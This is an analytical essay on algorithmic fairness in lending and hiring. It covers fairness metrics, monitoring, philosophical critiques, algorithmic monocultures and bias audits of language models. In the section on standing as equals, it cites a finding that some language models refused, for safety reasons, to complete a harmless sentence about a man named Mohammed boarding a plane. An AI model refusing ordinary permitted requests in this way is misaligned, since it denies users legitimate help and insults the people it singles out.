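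Removing human review would also remove a way of catching the model's mistakes. In Amsterdam, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked whether a flagged case deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third decided. Staff could also refer applications that the model hadn't flagged, and the city trained them not to trust the model too much. When staff have that much discretion, an organization has to measure the gap both before and after review. If reviewers mostly overrule the model in one group, the organization can ask them why. They may have found a real error, or nobody may have told them what the adjustment was for.

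### What to monitor

Hilde Weerts, whose work on justifying fairness constraints came up earlier, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. Checks before launch are still worthwhile, but they can't replace records of what happens later. For every application, the lender should keep the score, the threshold, the model version, the recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any override. It also needs group data, or estimates where the law prevents collection. A workable plan might look like this:

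| What to compare between groups | When the lender knows it | What could trigger a review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rates, before and after human review | Immediately | The gap exceeds the tolerance, or either group's rate changes sharply |
| Overrides among people with the same score | Immediately | Reviewers overrule the model more often in one group |
| Repayment at each score | After the loans fall due | Scores are no longer accurate in one group |
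| Repayment in a small random sample of people the model would refuse | After the loans fall due | Many more repay than the scores predict |
| Borrowers' later credit standing | A year or more later | A group's average falls |

The last row matters because a lender's accuracy can improve while its borrowers do worse. In an extreme simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, repayment never raised anyone's score and default lowered it. Lending to more Black applicants then made the lender's later decisions more accurate, because it became easier to correctly refuse people who had defaulted.

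How often to check depends on the number of applicants. If 65% of each group gets a loan, the monthly gap in approval rates has a margin of error of about 13 points with 100 applicants per group and about 4 points with 1,000. A small lender that reviewed every monthly gap above 10 points would spend much of its time on chance variation.

One solution is to alert only when a single period's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range, as an Amazon monitoring tool does. Narla instead uses a cumulative sum, which can catch a small excess that persists. In its usual form, the monitor updates a running total S at each check, in percentage points:

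new S = max(0, old S + gap − 11)

The 11 is a 10-point limit plus 1 point of slack, and S triggers an alert when it exceeds 10. A steady gap of 13 points adds 2 to S at each check and triggers an alert at the sixth. The lender's original 30-point gap would trigger an alert at the first check.

Narla tested this monitor in a simulation on the 21 models from the eight evaluations described earlier. The simulation applied demographic parity to each model, then steadily moved the model's gap 60% of the way back to its original value. The monitor flagged nine models within two checks of deployment, because the constraint had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged another five models seven or eight checks into the simulated drift and never flagged the remaining seven.

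Narla simulated drift rather than observing it, and fixed the size of each change in advance. All five models flagged during the drift came from the same law school records. The test therefore shows how the alert rule behaves, but not how often deployed models drift. The seven unflagged models include the Lending Club model whose adjustment sharply raised the share of borrowers flagged in every income group. The gap stayed small throughout, so a monitor that tracks only the gap would miss this change.

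Events such as retraining, a new version from a vendor or a move into a new market should prompt a review even without an alert. Whatever replaces a suspended model also needs monitoring. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

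## Whether equal rates answer unjust inequality

Suppose the example lender makes its 1,300 loans under equalized odds, and its monitoring shows that the error rates stay equal. In both groups it approves 81.5% of the people who would repay and 48.5% of those who would default. Many critics think that even a lender that did this perfectly would have done little about injustice, because it would only have divided up one good, at one moment. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. (Narayanan is also one of the three authors of *Fairness and Machine Learning*.)

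Equalized odds does not constrain the price of loans. Suppose a lender loses a tenth of the loan when a borrower defaults, and charges each borrower just enough interest to break even at their score. A borrower with score s then pays an interest rate of 0.1 × (1 − s)/s, which is 2.5% at a score of 0.8, 10% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans at 2.5% | 500 | 200 |
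| Loans at 10% | 150 | 300 |
| Loans at 40% | 30 | 120 |
| Average rate among borrowers who repay | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| Loans that end in default | 199 of 680 = 29% | 286 of 620 = 46% |

The lender still meets equalized odds, although it charges about twice as much interest to people in B who repay. Suppose also that B's lower repayment rate comes from worse schools. The lender's rule doesn't change the schools, so the next generation of applicants will probably have similar base rates.

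### Standing as equals

In her 1999 essay *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians had become too concerned with who gets what. Her main target, as Arneson (1999) notes in a reply, was luck egalitarianism. Anderson thinks the aim should be a society whose members relate as equals, without oppression. Shares of goods still matter on this view, mainly because everyone needs enough to take part in society as an equal. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Iris Marion Young had made the related argument that opportunities and self-respect are not possessions that someone can hand out, because they depend on the rules and relationships that shape what people can do.

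*What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) applies both philosophers' ideas to fairness metrics. Kong takes from Anderson three kinds of hierarchy that a society of equals would not have. In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes mark a group as deserving contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions routinely give one group's interests more weight. In a hierarchy of domination, people are under the arbitrary power of others who don't have to answer to them.

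All three could persist under equalized odds. The lender's staff might treat everyone from B as a likely defaulter. The lender might have designed its application form around A's steady salaries without checking whether it suited B's irregular incomes. The lender might also refuse to explain its decisions to people who have nowhere else to borrow.

One reply is that respect is also a good, so a lender or developer could distribute it equally. Kong answers that respect is a relationship between people and can't be divided into portions. Trying to distribute it also tends to go wrong in practice. Kong cites a finding that some language models refused, for safety reasons, to complete a sentence about a man named Mohammed boarding a plane, but completed one about a man named John with a trip to Hawaii. The refusals were still insulting, even though the negative portrayals had been removed.

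Kong still thinks distribution matters. A job site that shows men to employers more often than women does a distributive wrong, and Kong wants developers to address such wrongs too. This seems right for lending, where a wrongly refused applicant's main complaint is usually about not getting the loan.

The relational view can also count against separate thresholds. The legal scholar Martha Minow describes a "dilemma of difference," in which treating everyone alike can preserve the effects of past wrongs, but special treatment can stigmatize the people it is meant to help. If people learned that the lender approves 120 people in B who score 0.2 but only 30 people in A with that score, some might regard B's loans as charity, including those to the 200 people in B with the highest score.

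### Recognition as a separate demand

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, argue that justice has two requirements, and that meeting one doesn't guarantee the other. They follow the philosopher Nancy Fraser, whose standard is "parity of participation", meaning that all adults can deal with one another as peers. To do this, people need enough material resources, and they need recognition, which means institutions whose norms don't treat some kinds of people as worth less.

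Fraser illustrates the difference with a Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop. The banker has plenty of money but lacks recognition. Workers can also lose their livelihoods without anyone having looked down on them, as when a company moves a factory abroad to save money.

In the lender's case, a person in B with a score of 0.8 gets a loan at the best rate but may still face suspicious questions at the branch that staff don't ask customers from A. Even if the staff became perfectly courteous, B's repayment rate would still be 41%.

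Engelmann and Susser write mainly about systems that produce text and images, where developers often try to fix harmful portrayals by making them more accurate. They object that an accurate portrayal can also help keep a group subordinate. Image searches for "doctor" once returned mostly men and searches for "nurse" mostly women, which roughly matched the American workforce but reinforced the idea that medicine is for men. The argument applies less directly to a credit score, which the public rarely sees and which must be accurate to be useful. It applies more clearly if the lender publishes default rates by group or uses a chatbot that talks down to customers from certain neighbourhoods.

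Demands for recognition also need a test, since people can make them for bad reasons. Fraser would reject a white supremacist's complaint that living alongside other races damages his self-esteem, because satisfying him would subordinate others. Fraser denies that any metric or algorithm can apply this test and leaves it to public argument. A lender can contribute to that argument by publishing its rules, but it can't settle it alone.

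### Ideals and repairs

In a society with equal schools and no history of exclusion, A and B might well have the same spread of scores, and one threshold would then give them equal error rates. It doesn't follow that a lender brings such a society closer by equalizing the error rates now. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that much of the research on fair machine learning makes this mistake.

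Political philosophers disagree about whether to approach injustice through ideal or non-ideal theory. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society and measures the real one by its distance from that ideal. Non-ideal theory starts from actual complaints and asks what caused them, what would help, and who should act. Its supporters still use ideals, but they treat them as hypotheses about what might work and revise them if they fail.

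Fazelpour and Lipton find three weaknesses in fairness metrics used as ideals. The first is that the metrics miss wrongs that don't involve a comparison. A judge who denies parole to everybody, whatever the facts, treats all groups equally but wrongs nearly everyone. A lender that refused everyone would satisfy equalized odds, because both rates would be zero for every group.

Metrics can also point to the wrong remedy because they ignore causes. In American universities, Asian students are overrepresented relative to white students, and white students relative to Black students. Both gaps violate demographic parity, but only the second results from discrimination against the group that is behind. Fazelpour and Lipton also describe an experiment with admissions data from a computer science programme. A model had to admit men and women at equal rates without access to applicants' gender, so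 it favoured applicants in subfields that women had tended to choose. This left women worse off if they applied in male-dominated subfields, where women were scarcest.

Finally, a metric doesn't determine who is responsible for correcting an injustice. If poor schools caused B's lower repayment rate, the education authorities should act first. But if they have done nothing for thirty years, Rawls's principles can't determine how much of the authorities' task falls to the lender, because he worked them out on the assumption that nearly everyone would comply with them.

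Fazelpour and Lipton don't settle the question either. They ask for causal knowledge and human judgement, which is good advice but doesn't give the lender a rule for deciding this month's applications. They helpfully interpret the impossibility theorems as showing that one decision-maker can't end every disparity alone, because the lender controls only its own decisions, while the base rates result from the actions of many others. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that fairness is impossible.

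### Changing what the decision does

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) proposes changes both before and after the decision. In his relational response, a government can act before the decision to reduce the inequality that makes one group look worse, for instance by improving schools. In his structural response, an institution can reduce the harm to people who receive an unfavourable decision. With bail, for example, courts could stop detaining people charged with minor offences, or offer high-risk defendants support instead of jail.

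Green thinks algorithms can help with both, though they are often unnecessary. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes one system that fits his proposal, built with the human services department of Allegheny County in the United States, which uses predictions to direct rental assistance to people who need it.

The lender could make two structural changes itself. One is to charge everyone the same interest rate. A rate of about 6% would bring in as much as the present three rates, and people in B who repay would no longer pay twice as much as those in A. But a rival could then offer 2.5% to borrowers who score 0.8, and the lender would be left with the riskier ones. So the change would probably need a law that binds all lenders, or public money.

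The other is to make a default less damaging, perhaps with a payment plan that leaves a smaller mark on the borrower's record. On Liu and colleagues' figures, 75 points gained for a repaid loan and 150 lost for a default, the equalized odds rule changes B's average credit standing by

(334 × 75 − 286 × 150) / 1,000 = −17.9 points

If a default cost only 50 points, the average would *rise* by 10.8 points, with exactly the same approvals and error rates. (This assumes that milder penalties don't lead more people to default, and that later lenders can still tell who is a good risk.)

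Only some of these reforms could escape the impossibility theorems. Better schools could in time give both groups the same base rate, and calibration and equal error rates would then no longer necessarily conflict. Softer penalties leave the conflict in place but make it matter less. Green partly concedes this when he writes that the impossibility would not arise, or would at least be less concerning.

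Green also accepts that formal criteria are suitable if the gap doesn't reflect a social hierarchy and the decision doesn't make one worse. Whether these conditions hold is difficult to decide because it is politically contested. He notes that supporters of formal fairness tend to think both conditions hold even for bail, and he wants disadvantaged communities to have a strong say.

### Merit on the institution's terms

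Equalized odds gives equally deserving people an equal chance, and a lender counts people as deserving if they would repay. Kasy and Abebe object in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) that this adopts the institution's own aim as the standard of justice. By that standard, an employer that could predict productivity perfectly and simply maximized its profits would be hiring fairly by definition, however unequal the results.

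For example, the lender's approval rates for the two groups now differ by 6 points under equalized odds. Perfect predictions always satisfy equalized odds, but they would widen the difference to 18 points, the full gap in base rates. The lender would then deny loans to everyone who would default, whatever had caused their difficulties.

Kasy and Abebe also object that fairness criteria ignore what people have outside the decision. In one example, workers belong to a rich or a poor group and are either productive or not, and the four combinations are equally common. Members of the rich group start with 1 unit of income, and a job adds 1 to anyone's income. If a subsidy leads an employer to hire everyone in the poor group as well as the productive workers in the rich group, three quarters of people end up with 1 and a quarter with 2. Without the subsidy, the employer hires only productive workers,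 which satisfies predictive parity but leaves a quarter of people with nothing, half with 1 and a quarter with 2.

They tested the idea on the COMPAS data by estimating how changes to the risk scores would affect time in jail.

| Scenario | Reoffended, among people labelled higher risk (Black, white) | Average days in jail (Black, white) | Interquartile range, everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
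| Scores one point lower for Black defendants and one point higher for white defendants | 67%, 55% | 49, 37 | 24 days |
| Actual scores | 64%, 60% | 53, 29 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 66, 43 | 60 days |

Predictive parity improves with each row. The racial gap in jail time roughly doubles from the first row to the second, then hardly changes. The spread among all defendants more than doubles in the last row. The estimates assume that the recorded features capture everything that influences both the scores and jail time, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. The simulation provides better evidence that predictive parity and equality can move in opposite directions than it does about how many days anyone would serve.

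Their third complaint is about inequality within each group. Under equalized odds, the 200 people in B with the best scores can borrow at 2.5%, while 380 of the 500 with the worst scores get no loan and the other 120 get one at 40%. Comparing B's averages with A's can't reveal this inequality.

Kasy and Abebe then ask who chose the aim. One way to examine that choice is to work out whose gains a decision rule implicitly values. If a loan would cost the lender 1 and benefit the applicant by 5, refusing it makes sense only if the applicant's gains count for less than a fifth as much as the lender's money. A rule that refuses the loan has the same effect as that judgement, even though most lenders would say they never made it.

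### What a lender can answer for

These objections show that equal error rates are not enough for justice, but not that unequal error rates are harmless or that a lender may ignore them until the schools improve. Equalized odds gets loans to 24 more creditworthy people in B, which is a real benefit to them, although it also approves 69 fewer in A.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan offer a principled defence of partial remedies in *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of their textbook. They describe a view between formal equality of opportunity and Rawls's broader version. Under this middle view, a decision-maker should discount differences that come from past injustice or misfortune. On Kong's reading of the book, they favour this view, which they connect with equal error rates, because it acknowledges injustice but still gives model builders something to do.

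A measurable duty is also easier to enforce. A regulator can compute error rates from a lender's records, where outcomes are known, and order the lender to reduce the gap between groups. An order to end social hierarchy would be much harder to check, and lenders would have an incentive to deny that their decisions reinforce one. Measuring gaps can lead to deeper changes. Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison of equally scored patients prompted work on a different outcome for the hospital software to predict, and Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model after measuring who was wrongly flagged.

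A company might mistake the measurement for proof that its system is fair. Fazelpour and Lipton report that the hiring company Pymetrics used a single metric, demographic parity, to call its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". They still regard many metrics as useful for finding disparities that need investigation. A regulator could guard against false claims of fairness by requiring companies to publish the counts and their reasons for choosing the metric.

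Defenders can also widen the metrics. Baumann and colleagues' framework already lets a lender compare benefits instead of approvals, and Kasy and Abebe propose an audit that covers people who never applied. The auditor chooses an outcome that matters to people, such as income, and a measure of its inequality. The effect of replacing an old rule with a new one is then approximately

change in inequality = α × average of [(new chance of approval − old chance) × effect of approval]

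The average is over applicants, α is the share of the population who apply, and the last term is the estimated effect on the chosen measure of approving a given person.

If inequality is measured as the difference between the groups' average credit standing, moving from the single threshold to equalized odds widens the gap among applicants from 9 points to 24. If a tenth of each group applies, the gap in the whole population grows by about 1.5 points. An audit of error rates alone would show that those rates had become equal but would miss the wider gap in credit standing.

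This answers the complaint about narrow measurement fairly well, provided the auditor can estimate how loans affect people. It answers the complaint about standing and respect less well. The lender could count how often it explains refusals and how many appeals succeed in each group, which would reveal some forms of arbitrary power but much less about contempt.

### Whether repair is the lender's business

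Classical liberals make the opposite objection, that equalized odds already requires too much of a lender. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), Friedrich Hayek argued that because nobody distributes the results of a market, only people's conduct can be just or unjust, not the overall pattern of results. On this view, a lender that judges everyone by the same honest standard wrongs no one, even if B's schools are terrible.

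Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay on the social responsibility of business that a manager who spends company money on social goals is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to use the proceeds. He considered this a government's job. Here an unelected lender imposes the tax, and the 69 creditworthy people in A bear part of it.

The argument about authority is the stronger of the two. Voters can remove a government that taxes unfairly, and a government can spread the cost of better schools over everyone who can afford it. But this argument is about who should choose the policy, so it doesn't apply if a legislature requires lenders to narrow the gap, although Hayek and Friedman would have had other reasons to oppose such a law.

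It also assumes that a lender plays no part in B's disadvantage. But Barocas and colleagues describe Deborah Hellman's idea that a decision-maker can do wrong by compounding an earlier injustice. If poor schools left people in B with low incomes, a lender that charges them more because of those incomes adds a second disadvantage. Someone who rejects a duty to repair society might still accept this narrower duty not to compound injustice.

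The scope of the narrower duty is unclear. It gives the lender a reason to look for cheaper terms for people in B who would repay, but much less reason to lend to people who will probably default, since a bad debt would also compound the injustice. Green and Friedman would both make someone other than the lender responsible for improving the schools. Neither would have reason to object if the lender made a profit by buying rent records that identified more good borrowers in B.

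## Whether constraints fit the way AI systems allocate opportunities

The five criteria fit the example lender because its situation is unusually simple. One institution makes one yes-or-no decision about each applicant. Each applicant either would repay or wouldn't, even if the lender can't always find out, and the lender compares two groups chosen in advance. Many AI systems that affect who gets a job, a loan or good advice don't fit at least one of these assumptions. Several employers may use the same model, a language model may rank or describe people without deciding anything, and the people who lose out may share no characteristic that an auditor would think to check.

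### Ten employers and one screener

Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B all apply to the same ten employers, and half of each group is qualified. Each employer's screening software passes 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified in both groups. It gives everyone it passes a score of 0.8 and everyone else 0.2. Selection rates are 50% in both groups, the error rates match, and 80% of the people who pass in each group are qualified. The scores are also calibrated, so every employer meets all five criteria.

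What happens to the applicants depends on whether the employers make the same mistakes.

| | All ten share one screener | Ten independent screeners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified people whom each employer rejects | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Qualified people whom all ten reject | 200 | Almost certainly none |
| Unqualified people whom all ten reject | 800 | About 107 |

When screeners are independent, if one employer wrongly rejects a qualified person, the others are no more likely to do so. The chance that all ten wrongly reject the same qualified person is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. An auditor who examined each employer separately would find the same error rates with independent screeners as with a shared one. Comparing groups wouldn't reveal the difference either, because half of the 200 people shut out by the shared screener come from A and half from B.

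Buying different software helps only if the programs make different mistakes. If half of each employer's wrongful rejections fell on the same 100 people and the other half were independent, all ten employers would still reject those 100 people.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that exclusion across a whole sector is a moral problem even if no single employer wrongs anyone. An employer that rejects good applicants because of a meaningless quirk in their data mostly hurts its own business, and it has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests well. (Rejecting people because of their race is a different matter.) But if every employer's software reacts to the same quirk, a person can lose most of their chances of work. A harm that large needs a justification, which a meaningless quirk can't provide. An accurate rule provides some justification, but possibly not enough,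 because its accuracy shows only that it serves the employers.

One way to keep the same qualified applicants from being rejected by every employer is to randomize among models. Several models often predict equally well but make mistakes about different people. Suppose five such models each wrongly reject a different fifth of the qualified applicants, and each employer picks one of the five at random for each applicant. Every qualified applicant then has an 80% chance of being accepted by each employer, as with independent screeners, and no employer loses accuracy.

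### Measuring shared failures

Commercial AI systems tend to fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared products that recognize spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of recordings, three companies' systems failed 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%. The pattern held across all eleven datasets in the study.

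Improving one system did little for the cases that the other systems also got wrong. Such cases made up 27% of the system's earlier errors but, on average, only 10% of its corrections. Toups and colleagues also found a racial difference that accuracy figures alone would not show. Models for diagnosing skin conditions were more likely to all be right or all be wrong on images of darker skin, while dermatologists agreed with one another equally often across skin tones.

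Shared training data is one likely reason that different models fail the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained models for several prediction tasks, either on the same records or on separate samples from the same population. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often, though overall error rates barely changed. The effect was much weaker when measured by racial group than by individual, so an audit by race could easily miss it.

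Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models built on the same pretrained model failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch. The pretrained models were far smaller than current language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that employers who use the same language model will all reject the same applicants.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from actual hiring. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used Pymetrics, the company that had called its system free of bias. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each position, a model compares an applicant's play with that of at least 50 current employees and either recommends the applicant or does not. Pymetrics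 reuses the same game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance can affect a person's later applications.

Among people who applied for four positions, the software rejected 10% for all four. Among those who applied for ten, it rejected 4% for all ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if rejections had been independent across positions at that rate, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

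This gap is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks. In the example with ten independent screeners, about 107 of the 2,000 applicants (5.4%) are rejected by all ten, while the 50% rejection rate alone predicts 0.1%. The excess arises only because unqualified people do worse with every employer, as they should. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how suitable the applicants were.

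They also compared Pymetrics with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections were close to independent. But the experimenters had designed those applications to be equally appealing, which ruled out the most common reason for someone to do badly everywhere, a weaker application.

In a simulation, Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But people don't apply for every job. If applicants chose among positions linked by shared applicants to the ones they had actually applied for, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

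In the same records, the result of an audit depends on whether the auditor pools all positions or tests each one separately. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths guideline. But 10.6% of the positions that could be tested separately had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap that was statistically significant even after a correction for running hundreds of tests. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. These figures cover only the minority of applicants who reported their race.

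Pooling can hide such gaps completely. If 90% of group A and 60% of group B pass for one job, and 30% of A and 60% of B pass for another, then with equal numbers of applicants the vendor's overall pass rate is 60% for both groups. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to let vendors merge data from many employers in this way.

### Whether variety leaves fewer people out

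In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden, who devised the coin example, and Manish Raghavan reply that a shared screener doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If ten employers fill 500 vacancies in total, 1,500 of the 2,000 applicants don't get a job, whatever software the employers use. An employer whose first choice has taken another job moves on to the next person on the list. With three candidates, two jobs and every ranking equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of ending up without work, whether or not the employers share a ranking. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that getting past a screener is worth much to someone who still doesn't get the job.

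This is a strong objection to the claim that variety reduces unemployment. It is weaker against a complaint about *who* goes without a job, because a shared mistake can keep a good candidate out in favour of worse ones. Hedden and Raghavan take that problem more seriously. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that two firms can each do best by adopting the same, more accurate algorithm and yet hire worse people on average than if both had kept their own methods. This happens because the second firm gets no independent assessment from a ranking that the first has already used.

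In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, employers made the best hires when they all used the average of their separate estimates. They did almost as well when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all used a single shared one. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that averaging is practical, because somebody would have to collect and maintain all the information that the separate firms now gather. But they expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can hire good candidates whom its rivals overlook.

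Lending differs from hiring because the number of loans isn't fixed in the same way. If the ten employers were lenders with the same error rates, and each lent to everyone who passed, independent models would let almost every creditworthy person borrow from someone. But 89% of the people who would default could also find a lender, compared with 20% under a shared model. New information about borrowers, such as the rent records in the earlier example, can reduce mistaken refusals without increasing defaults as much.

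### More routes to a good life

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar et al., 2023) analyzes exclusion using legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. Fishkin starts from Bernard Williams's imaginary society in which warriors have all the wealth and respect, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes a warrior. A fairness criterion would check the contest for errors. A Rawlsian would also give every child the same training. Fishkin objects that even then, a child with a gift for music or carpentry has no way to flourish, because one test of one set of talents decides who gets everything worth having.

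A bottleneck is more severe when it affects more people and opportunities, and when it controls them more strictly. Fishkin thinks severity can justify intervention even if the test itself is legitimate. This argument is more liberal than egalitarian, because it concerns people's freedom to shape their own lives and could allow large inequalities between those lives.

Jain and colleagues conclude that people need more than one real chance. Ten vendors whose products all favour the same applicants would not give anyone else more chances, while a single algorithm that excluded a different 1% of people each year might be acceptable. They want the American employment regulator to collect data on rejections across employers, because no firm can see the whole pattern from its own records. A rule against gaps in employment may seem harmless to one firm, but if every firm applies it, people who stopped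 work to raise children or recover from illness cannot get hired. The lawsuit against Workday includes an allegation about such gaps. Employers could test for different skills, or let applicants explain a gap.

Hedden and Raghavan's objection applies only partly to Fishkin's theory, because the theory doesn't treat the number of good positions as fixed. Fishkin also argues that fewer goods should depend on winning a competition. But these are changes for governments and whole industries to make. For an employer choosing a threshold, the main lesson is that copying its competitors' screener has a drawback that its own audit won't show.

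### Models without a defined decision

A general-purpose language model violates more of the assumptions. An employer can ask the same model to summarize a résumé, rank forty candidates or draft a rejection letter, and an applicant can ask it what salary to request. Equal opportunity compares decisions with outcomes, but a summary isn't a decision, so no later outcome can show that it was a false negative. A question about salary may have several good answers. Engelmann and Susser note that the standard criteria assume a system makes one kind of prediction-based decision about a population, which is not how generative systems work.

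Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that no large language model can satisfy these fairness criteria across all its uses. Requirements differ between populations and tasks, and meeting a criterion in one setting doesn't guarantee meeting it in another. The example lender's error rates for B, for instance, depended on the spread of B's scores. If thousands of employers use the same model, they will apply it to different mixes of applicants.

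Hiding group membership is even less feasible in language than in lending, because text is full of clues to it. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a story in which Alice has an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting Portugal to hide her national origin would also remove the reason the trip was easy.

Systems that each meet a fairness constraint may not meet it when combined. If group B's pass rate is 85% of group A's at a language model's screening stage and again at interview, each stage meets the four-fifths (80%) guideline, but B's overall pass rate is only 72% of A's.

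The paper's title makes a stronger claim than a practitioner needs to accept. Most of these problems come from asking whether a model is fair *in general*, and Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluating it in specific contexts.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

Many tests of language models change a name or a pronoun and check that the answer stays the same. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the answer should sometimes change. American law makes men but not women subject to a compulsory draft, so a model that gives both the same answer about whether they can be drafted is wrong. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may also do more harm than calling a girl one, because it draws on a stereotype. The first example depends on a fact and the second on a value judgement, and the paper separates them because they require different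 corrections.

One study tested ten models on 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios and found that existing methods of reducing bias can make results worse on this measure. Google's Gemini gave a public example in 2024, when it varied the race and gender of people in pictures of historical settings where nearly everyone had been a white man.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) disputes the cause, proposing that models can often recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Across ten models and four benchmarks, models did significantly better when its method made them identify any relevant difference before deciding than when they used a single step. If this explanation is right, the failure is partly procedural, and users may be able to correct it without retraining the model.

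The argument has limits in hiring, because knowing that a law treats men and women differently is no reason to score their résumés differently. Someone still has to decide which differences are relevant. Defenders and critics of formal equality have long disagreed about this, and a benchmark can settle the question only by building in an answer.

### Putting a language model inside a hiring decision

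Two audits from 2025 show how much the results of name-changing tests depend on the set-up. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned identities. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models scored women higher and Black men lower. The estimated effect on the chance of being hired was about 1 to 3 percentage points.

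*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Karvonen and Marks, found that instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand for only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring women and Black candidates. The two audits' results match for women but not for Black men, so an employer can't infer the direction of its own model's bias from someone else's test. Newer models may also behave differently from those in either audit.

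Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct these differences by locating the patterns in a model's internal activity that track race and gender, and neutralizing them while the model ran. This brought the differences below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. An employer that rents a model over the internet generally can't access its internal activity, so the vendor would have to make the correction. The correction also suits a model that screens applicants better than a general assistant, which sometimes has to take a person's gender into account.

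Tests of this kind measure whether changing a name changes the result, which none of the five criteria measure. The example lender's single threshold would pass such a test because it ignores the group, but it still fails four of the five criteria. An employer that cares about unequal results therefore needs to check the criteria as well. It can do so once it has fixed the job, the prompt, the model version and the cut-off for an interview, because these define the decision to be checked.

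| Criterion | What the employer needs in order to check it |
| --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Applicants' groups and a record of who got an interview |
| Equal opportunity and equalized odds | Also a way to estimate how the people it rejected would have performed |
| Calibration within groups | Scores that estimate the chance of a stated outcome, not just a ranking or a mark out of ten |
| Predictive parity | Enough hires, employed for long enough to judge their work |

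Most employers will be able to check only the first row soon after they start. A new prompt or model version can change the results, so employers should repeat the check after each change.

### Whether to allocate by prediction at all

Every criterion so far is based on the assumption that someone should predict an outcome and give opportunities to people with high scores. Equal error rates don't justify that assumption. If the example lender allocated its 1,300 loans by lottery among its 2,000 applicants, everyone would have a 65% chance, which would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds without any model. Prediction has to be justified by its results. The benefit is substantial here, since borrowers would repay 815 loans under the best equalized odds rule, compared with only 650 under the lottery, and each default can hurt the borrower too.

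Other goods are less like loans. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object, among other things, that an accurate forecast of how people will fare doesn't show how a decision would affect them. Suppose a city has 100 places on a job-training course and 200 applicants. Half the applicants have an 80% chance of finding work without the course and 85% with it. The other half have a 30% chance without it and 50% with it.

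| Who gets the training | Expected number who find work, out of 200 |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 110 |
| The 100 most likely to succeed after training | 115 |
| 100 people chosen by lottery | 122.5 |
| The 100 who gain most from training | 130 |
| Everyone (200 places) | 135 |

Choosing the people most likely to succeed does worse than drawing lots, even though the predictions are perfectly accurate. It would still look better in the city's records, because 85% of the trainees would find work. If past disadvantage explains why other people have lower chances, choosing this way also sends help to those who need it least. Jain and colleagues cite the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson's worry that allocating by likelihood of success predictably reproduces existing patterns of inequality.

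The principle of careers open to talents is easier to defend for jobs, where other people depend on the work, than for training meant to make people employable. Few patients would want a hospital to choose a surgeon by lottery from all applicants. Where claims are based on need, as with the hospital programmes for very sick patients, the institution may still have to make predictions, but it should predict illness or the benefit of treatment.

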